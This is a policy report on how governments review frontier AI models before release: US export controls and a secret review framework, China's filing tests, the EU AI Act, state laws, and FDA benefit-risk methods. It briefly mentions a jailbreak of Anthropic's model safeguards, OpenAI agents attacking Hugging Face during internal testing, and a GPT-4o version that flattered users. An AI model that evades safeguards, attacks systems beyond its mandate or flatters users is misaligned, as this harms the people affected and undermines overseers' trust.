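CAISI lost much of its public role. Within days of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, according to the same article. Companies would still submit models, but the public would not see most of the results. Under the order, the NSA's director makes the designation, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted.

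### The 2026 export-control shutdown

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to reports cited in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

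The Commerce Department acted under national security export controls. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the controls could apply to an office in San Francisco. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control authority of this kind.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. The safeguards at issue were meant to limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

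The standoff ended through negotiation. In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Customers began to regain access on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, though some accounts give 19, seemingly because they count the day access returned. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

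The government can use export law to block a model quickly. That speed was valuable if the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed. Anthropic also made commitments it might not otherwise have made. But export law is an odd way to do this because it sorts users by nationality rather than by what they might do. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's foreign safety researchers could not.

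The secrecy also invited suspicion that the June directive was retaliation against Anthropic, which outsiders could not rule out because the letter gave no reasons. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand to remove limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. These events do not show that the directive was retaliation, and the two sides had been on better terms since April.

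Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in the week of the order that it would comply with the voluntary scheme. Its next major release, GPT-5.6, tested that promise before the agencies had finished writing the rules. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the model's debut on 9 July. De Mooy describes a two-week gated rollout in which only approved organisations could use the model. The restriction apparently ended with the July debut.

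This resembled staged release, but nobody published what evidence would have delayed the next stage. The legal basis is also unclear. De Mooy finds none beyond government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That calculation must have been easy after the Anthropic shutdown. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on 21 July.

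The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials chose not to publish the framework and that the order does not classify it, though people often call it classified. The order does classify the cyber benchmarks. The threshold for a covered model is also classified, and officials share it "as appropriate".

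US officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on the review framework on 4 August 2026. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who has access to them. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

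The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run, and it explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This is a large gap, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. Export controls like those used in June would have come too late for an open model. The exclusion has a practical excuse where foreign developers are concerned. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary American scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

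A month later, company sources still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Those at the August briefing were relying on memory because officials had not let them photograph the document. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

### Is the process fair?

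De Mooy accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and known outcomes, from a reservation of discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. Other regulators already pass most of her tests.

A developer should be able to tell in advance whether a model will need review, which is impossible if the threshold is secret and the definition is vague. The government could publish a rough threshold based on the computing power used in training and keep the detailed tests classified. Secrecy is justified for cyber tests because, if they were published, developers would know what to train for and attackers might learn what to try. Export rules have long used published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, such as key length or processor speed. An AI threshold would need regular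 revision because developers can greatly improve a model after its main training with little extra computing.

The 30-day limit means little without rules for when the period starts and what happens when it ends. De Mooy wants the developer to be allowed to release the model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This is the reverse of drug approval, but it is close to the FDA's rule for first trials in people, which a company may begin 30 days after the agency receives its application unless the agency orders a hold. This default suits a review scheme with no power to refuse release, but it would suit an approval regime less well because an understaffed reviewer could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

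In June, Anthropic was given neither written reasons nor a right of appeal. It had to guess at the concern from what it had heard, and its recourse was weeks of talks with the department that had issued the directive. The executive order provides no appeal and doesn't require reviewers to give written reasons, although even a research ethics board must give its reasons when it rejects a study. De Mooy asks for a written explanation, with narrow security redactions, and an appeal to a different authority.

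The public gets even less information than the developers. The framework contains no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, and the order to CAISI closed the main source of published government findings. De Mooy suggests publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. An adversary would probably learn little from them.

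De Mooy puts the number of trusted partners with early access at roughly 100 and notes that no one has published the criteria for choosing them. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and critics told Nolan (2026) that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

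The White House has said little to defend the secrecy. An official told Axios in August that the administration would not share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. Semafor asked for the reasons and got no reply, though officials had told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework. Adam Thierer, who had called an FDA for AI a recipe for stagnation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. He is right that a voluntary scheme can work like a licence if companies fear the consequences of refusing. Under a public licensing law, companies would at least know what those consequences were.

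### What the review leaves out

The review under the order measures cyber capability. The reported framework refers more broadly to national security risks, which might include biological weapons, but outsiders cannot tell how far it extends. The published process does not cover other kinds of harm. A model like the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users could pass the review without anyone checking for that fault. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from the concern with AI safety in Biden's order to a concern with security.

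No published step includes an assessment of a model's benefits. The order contains general praise for innovation, but it does not request evidence of benefit from developers or direct the NSA's director to weigh benefits against risks. It also does not mention long-term effects on users or anyone else. The process most resembles a risk threshold, except that crossing it triggers government access rather than a duty to add safeguards or stop.

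The government's review also largely excludes internal deployment. A developer's access period comes before a planned release, and officials have encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. By then, a company may have been using the model for months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test, and a review timed to release could easily have missed them.

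### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step dealt with some of this, again through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls meant to ensure that models do not enter digital systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet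 by then to review compliance.

These controls address misbehaviour by the models themselves, which the June order barely addresses, and they could apply long before release. An external audit is also better than a company assessing itself. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published milestones give neither the auditor nor the government power to stop a deployment. The audits' usefulness will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, which the White House announcement did not settle.

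On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. In November the Justice Department added a task force to work with him on fraud and foreign interference, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force's announced tasks do not include reviewing models.

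Clayton's group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Counting from 4 October, the deadline is around 1 February 2027. The group will also examine how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, which the August framework had left open.

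The Super Intelligence Force seems unlikely to recommend an approval regime. Its charter warns against overregulation and calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton rejects a pause in development and argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI. He wants to follow the example of aviation, where he says the country promoted the industry and safety at the same time. Aviation is an awkward precedent for his position because no airline may carry passengers in a new design until the FAA has certified it.

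## What do the European Union, China and the American states require?

In China, a company may not open a generative AI service to the public until a regulator has tested it and accepted the company's paperwork. The European Union and the American states mostly let developers decide whether to launch, but developers must document the risks and may have to answer for them later.

### How a Chinese company gets permission

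China's main rule is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the government. In practice, that phrase covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator. The Measures do not mention approval, and the filing procedure, which comes from an older rule on recommendation algorithms, lets companies file up to ten working days after launch.

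The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs a much stricter procedure for generative AI. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. The company completes the older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality.
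2. If the product is for the public, the company tests it and submits a self-assessment. It attaches its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its user agreement.
3. The company gives the regulator's provincial office test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can try the model before launch.
4. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model with further training and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
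5. The regulator accepts the filing, and the service can open.

The lawyers disagreed about some of this, including whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to Beijing. Practice may vary by province.

Scholars have also disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese regulation, cited lawyers who had seen many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that officials had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's view, since the regulator gets access before launch and can keep a product offline. China therefore requires approval for public services in practice, though its legal text describes a filing.

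A company cannot formally fail the filing process, because it can always adjust the model and resubmit. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many products it has held back or for how long. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process, but 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have wanted to launch anything. A company that keeps having to resubmit also seems to have no formal refusal to challenge.

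### What the Chinese test measures

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives the details. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which are among the companies tested under the standard, helped to draft it.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. The second covers discrimination, and the other three cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

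The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers and update it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each type of risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and read the model's answers, and they run another check of at least 1,000 with keyword filters or classifier software. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

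A model could score well on that test by refusing to discuss sensitive topics. The standard therefore adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". It may refuse at most 5% of these. The 90% requirement is in the body of the standard, while the refusal rates and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix marked "for reference".

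These pass marks are more open than anything in the American federal review under Executive Order 14409, whose threshold is classified. A Chinese developer can run most of the test itself and estimate whether it will pass. But the developer also writes the questions for that test, and the government has not published what its officials ask when they log in to the test accounts. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to come first.

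The scheme's heavy emphasis on content is the main reason not to copy it for frontier models. Its 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its operators' control. A question about making a nerve agent might come under terrorism or danger to health, but the test covers only what a model says, and an agent can break into a network without saying anything objectionable. The pass mark would also be far too lenient, because a failure rate of one in ten is a nuisance when the failures are rude answers to provocative questions but a disaster when they are working instructions for a pathogen.

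Among its security measures, the standard requires developers to check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after important updates. Developers must also demonstrate the "necessity, applicability, and safety" of using generative AI in each field they serve. Demonstrating necessity is the closest the standard comes to requiring an assessment of benefits, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh necessity against the risks.

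Some people in China's AI industry want more than the filing standard requires. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance, which the filing standard does not contain. The paper's contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent and foreign academics, and it does not represent any government's position.

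### Scale and enforcement

The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had used a lighter procedure to register another 955 applications that run on models already on file. These figures count services and do not equal the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

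The number of generative AI services filed in China grew quickly, from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). One of the lawyers interviewed in 2024 said that the regulator was struggling with the volume and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that they had cut the average filing time in the city to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

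China reviews AI at scale before release, and it still had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June. Prior review is therefore administratively possible and does not necessarily halt the industry. China's example is much weaker evidence that a regulator could examine a frontier model for subtle deception in two months, because checking a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden content is far easier.

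Companies sometimes launch without filing. The regulator's 2025 campaign against AI misuse began with unfiled models, and Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that local penalties have mostly concerned illegal content and missing filings. Officials announced in July 2026 that they had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products in the first phase of another campaign, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that app stores must also check compliance before listing a service. It is less clear how closely companies follow the technical standard. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that they will always do so in the rush to develop new models.

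After launch, providers must also remove illegal content, retrain the model to prevent it, handle complaints and report to the authorities. The authorities may inspect the service and, in serious cases, suspend it. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

China imposes additional checks on chatbots that imitate people. The draft rules required an assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Picozza, 2026, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*). Providers would also have to notice signs of addiction or extreme distress and intervene. The final rules took effect in July 2026. Other regimes could usefully tie new assessments to the number of users, since a harm too rare to notice among a thousand users may affect enough people to matter among a million. These rules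 also deal with emotional dependence, which the American federal review does not cover.

The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore do not cover internal deployment, and the American federal review mostly does not cover it either.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems with a particular use and for general-purpose models.

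Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, grading students or assessing creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that already need outside certification under EU law, such as lifts and some machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

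For most of the high-risk purposes listed in the EU's AI Act, the maker checks the system's compliance itself. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants reviews its own documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration that the product complies, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It may then start selling the software without an official having to read the file first.

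The EU requires some AI systems to have a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to certify products. Certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need one if the maker has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, generally follows the product's own certification procedure. In these cases the EU requires prior permission, but it comes from a certifier that the maker usually chooses and pays.

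None of this is in force yet. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed purposes to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Once they apply, makers will have to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, and national authorities will be able to order a dangerous system off the market.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

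Frontier models come under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025), a model enters this category if evaluations show that it has "high-impact capabilities" or the European Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it.

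Caputo expected regulators to rely heavily on that number, because it is the only clear cutoff in the definition. He also thought it was becoming outdated. Developers had begun to improve models by letting them reason for longer before answering. That computing happens after training, so a capable model might stay below the cutoff. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it has to know about the model and have the staff to examine it.

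The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to do this. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework, which states the risk levels it will accept and the measures it will take at each. For each model, it then sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The code covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

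A signatory agrees not to release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. The company makes this judgement itself, and it does not have to wait for the AI Office to reply to the report before releasing the model. No one has to show that the model is useful.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

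These formal powers over frontier models are stronger than any American state's, but they do not amount to an approval regime. If the Commission is slow to act under the AI Act, the model stays on the market, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The Commission might sometimes act before a launch, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. It would have to build its case quickly, especially for an open model, because withdrawing one after release would achieve little.

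### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a report summarising those assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

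SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Neither the federal review nor the Chinese filing system requires this.

California's SB 53 does not give the state power to stop a release. The attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company misleads the public about catastrophic risk or ignores its own safety framework. But the law sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by describing it honestly and following it.

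*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen others, defends this approach as a way of gathering evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. So the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step, but think California still needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports.

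That is a reasonable defence of the law as a source of information but a poor reason to rely on it for protection, because verification after a release cannot prevent the harm the release causes. Verification also depends on competent outsiders, a need that two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies under state supervision certify AI developers who volunteered, and given those certified some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have set up a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither version would have given anyone the power to block a model.

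New York came closer to a ban with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons of mass destruction. Developers would not have needed the state's approval before deployment. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued if she disagreed, seeking a court order to stop the deployment as well as a fine.

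Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and replaced most of the text with disclosure duties modelled on SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The state can punish companies that fail to disclose or make false statements. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides state AI laws first.

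The loss of the ban matters, even though its wording was vague and "unreasonable risk" would have been hard to prove in court before anything had gone wrong. The ban would have given a company's lawyers a reason to object to a reckless launch, and made the danger of the model itself a legal question. Under the disclosure laws, the legal question is mainly whether the company told the truth and did what it had promised.

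Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles California's SB 53 but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, whereas the public in California depends largely on the company's own account. Developers do not have to wait for an audit before launching a model, though. OpenAI's three major releases between July and November 2026 would all fit between one annual audit and the next.

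| Regime | Trigger | Reviewer | Does anyone weigh benefit? | Power to block release? | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing of generative AI | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | The company, then the internet regulator | No | Yes, by withholding acceptance | Correct and report illegal content; reassess after important updates |
| EU: high-risk systems (from December 2027 and August 2028) | A listed sensitive use, or a safety role in certain regulated products | Usually the maker; a notified body in some cases | No | Only where the maker needs an outside certificate; authorities can order withdrawal later | Monitor the system; report serious incidents |
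| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The company; the Commission may evaluate | No | No prior permission; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Keep assessing risk; report serious incidents |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | The company; the state receives reports | No | No | Report incidents, normally within 15 days; summarise risks from internal use |
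| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The company; a state office oversees disclosure | No | No; the amendments removed the ban | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The company; an independent auditor from 2028 | No | No | Annual audit |

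## How can a reviewing body weigh benefit against risk?

None of the AI rules in China, the European Union or the American states requires anyone to weigh a system's benefits against its risks. The FDA must do this for every new drug and has published its method.

### The FDA's framework

Every drug can cause harm, so the FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out the form that its reviewers fill in. The form has four rows:

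- Analysis of condition covers what the disease does to patients and how serious it is.
- Current treatment options covers what else patients can take, and how well it works.
- Benefit covers what the trials found, including the size of the effect, how long it lasts and which patients gain most.
- Risk and risk management covers the harms, their severity and reversibility, and whether warnings or restrictions could limit them.

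In each row of the form, reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. A final summary gives the overall judgement. The form contains no score or formula, so two reviewers can disagree about the same evidence, but each has to write down why.

Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in a thousand. Reviewers would probably accept that risk if the drug extends life in a cancer that has no other treatment. They would refuse it if the drug relieves mild hay fever and pharmacies already sell several safer remedies. The liver data are identical in both cases, so the decision depends on the condition being treated and the alternatives available. A reviewer cannot assess either without knowing what the drug is for.

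Whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks depends partly on who takes it. A drug with a modest average effect may work very well in people whom other treatments haven't helped, and the FDA can approve it for them alone. The agency tolerates less risk in preventive medicines because the people who take them may be healthy.

The disease also determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. Some uncertainty always remains when the FDA decides, such as how often a rare side effect occurs or whether the benefit lasts. The FDA may accept more of it for a serious disease without good treatments than for a mild one with several. It can also approve a drug with conditions, such as a lower dose, a prominent warning, or a requirement for further studies.

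The FDA sometimes considers effects on people other than the patient. For vaccines, it considers how the disease spreads, and for opioid painkillers, it considers misuse and overdose among people who never had a prescription. This is a better precedent for AI than the Common Rule, under which research boards should disregard the long-range effects of new knowledge. But the FDA has decades of data about opioid addiction, and nobody has comparable data about a new AI model.

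### When is another month of testing worth it?

Some simple algebra shows what a decision to delay depends on. Suppose a developer has finished a model and a reviewer could test it for longer. Let:

- p be the chance that the model is seriously harmful
- L be the loss if the developer releases it and it is harmful
- s be the chance that the further test catches the problem
- B be the benefit of release per month
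- T be the length of the delay in months

The test avoids an expected loss of p × s × L, and the delay costs B × T. Leaving false alarms aside, the delay pays when

p × s × L > B × T

In an invented example, p = 2%, s = 0.6, L = $10 billion and B = $100 million per month. The test avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $120 million. It is therefore worth a one-month delay, which costs $100 million, but not a three-month delay, which costs $300 million. If L is ten times larger, the test avoids an expected loss of $1.2 billion, which justifies a delay of up to twelve months.

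Extending a test is justified only if it avoids more expected harm than it adds in cost. Suppose a second month would raise s, the chance of detecting a dangerous fault if one exists, from 0.6 to 0.8. That would avoid another 40 in expected harm but cost another 100, so the reviewer should stop after the first month, even though the second would sometimes find a dangerous fault that the first had missed.

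Tests also condemn safe models. Let f be the chance that the test fails a safe model, and V the further benefit lost when that happens. The delay now pays only when

p × s × L > B × T + (1 − p) × f × V

If the model would have been useful for a year before a successor replaced it, and the reviewer permanently blocks it after a month of testing, the public loses the other eleven months, so V is 1,100. With f at 5%, the expected loss from false alarms is about 54. This raises the total loss from the one-month test to 154, which is now more than the test's benefit. Among 1,000 such models, 20 would be harmful. The test would catch 12 of them but also block 49 safe ones, so about four out of five blocked models would be safe.

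The result depends heavily on what happens after a failed test. If the developer of a safe model can satisfy the reviewer within two more months, V falls to 200 and the expected loss from false alarms falls to only about 10, which makes the test worthwhile again. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 in November, which suggests that a refusal may mean months of delay rather than the loss of a whole product. A reviewer who lets developers repair and resubmit a model can therefore use a test that flags models more readily.

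### What drug delays have cost

For decades, drug regulators have risked two kinds of mistake. They can approve a useless or harmful drug, or refuse a good one. Delaying a good drug also keeps it from patients for a while. People harmed by a wrongly approved drug can often name it, but people who die waiting for a treatment may never hear of it.

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from the second mistake concerns the 1962 amendments to American drug law. Before them, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only on safety grounds. The amendments removed the deadline, made companies prove that their drugs worked, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula reached the market each year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year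 between 1963 and 1970.

To find out whether the law caused the fall, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. He fitted it to the years before the amendments. For the years after them, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

Fewer new drugs might have been a good thing if the ones kept off the market were useless. Peltzman looked for signs of this in hospital purchases, in the lists of drugs that two states would pay for, and in the American Medical Association's evaluations. The evaluations were the most favourable to the law, casting doubt on 16 of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 and on 9 of 94 introduced in 1964–70. But when he estimated the waste in money, it offset roughly the same share of the benefit in both periods. He concluded that the law had cut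 good and bad drugs alike, and that consumers lost as much as they would from a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

His model rests on only fifteen yearly observations, and companies may have been running out of easy discoveries anyway. He cites a comparison with Britain that counts somewhat against that explanation. New drugs reached the American market at 1.13 times the British rate in 1960–61 but at only 0.52 times that rate in 1966–71, and a worldwide shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries.

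The article also leaves out drug safety, which is a more serious limitation. Congress passed the amendments after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law, but some doctors had received it for experimental use. Nobody can observe the disasters that stricter trials prevented, and the estimate does not count their prevention as a benefit of the law. Peltzman therefore provides good evidence that approval rules can sharply reduce the supply of new products, but much weaker evidence about whether the rules cause more deaths than they prevent.

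Critics of the FDA often cite its delayed approval of beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI, the agency approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay says, citing unnamed experts, that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. Even if that figure is right, it counts only the harm from delaying a drug that worked. A full account would also include the useless and dangerous drugs that the same caution kept from patients.

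Regulators can move faster when the need is great. The economist Casey Mulligan, who revisited Peltzman's work, found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is evidence that delay can forfeit extremely large benefits.

A reviewing body can set the strength of evidence it requires by weighing the harm of wrong approvals against that of wrong refusals. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used American data on the burden of each disease to calculate the level that would minimise the combined harm of both errors. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional level. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the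 conventional level was too lenient.

In an earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) argue that the acceptable risk of approving an ineffective drug depends on the disease. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing one that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best limit on that risk was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. They also acknowledge that a dying patient and a drug company's shareholders would weigh the same mistake very differently.

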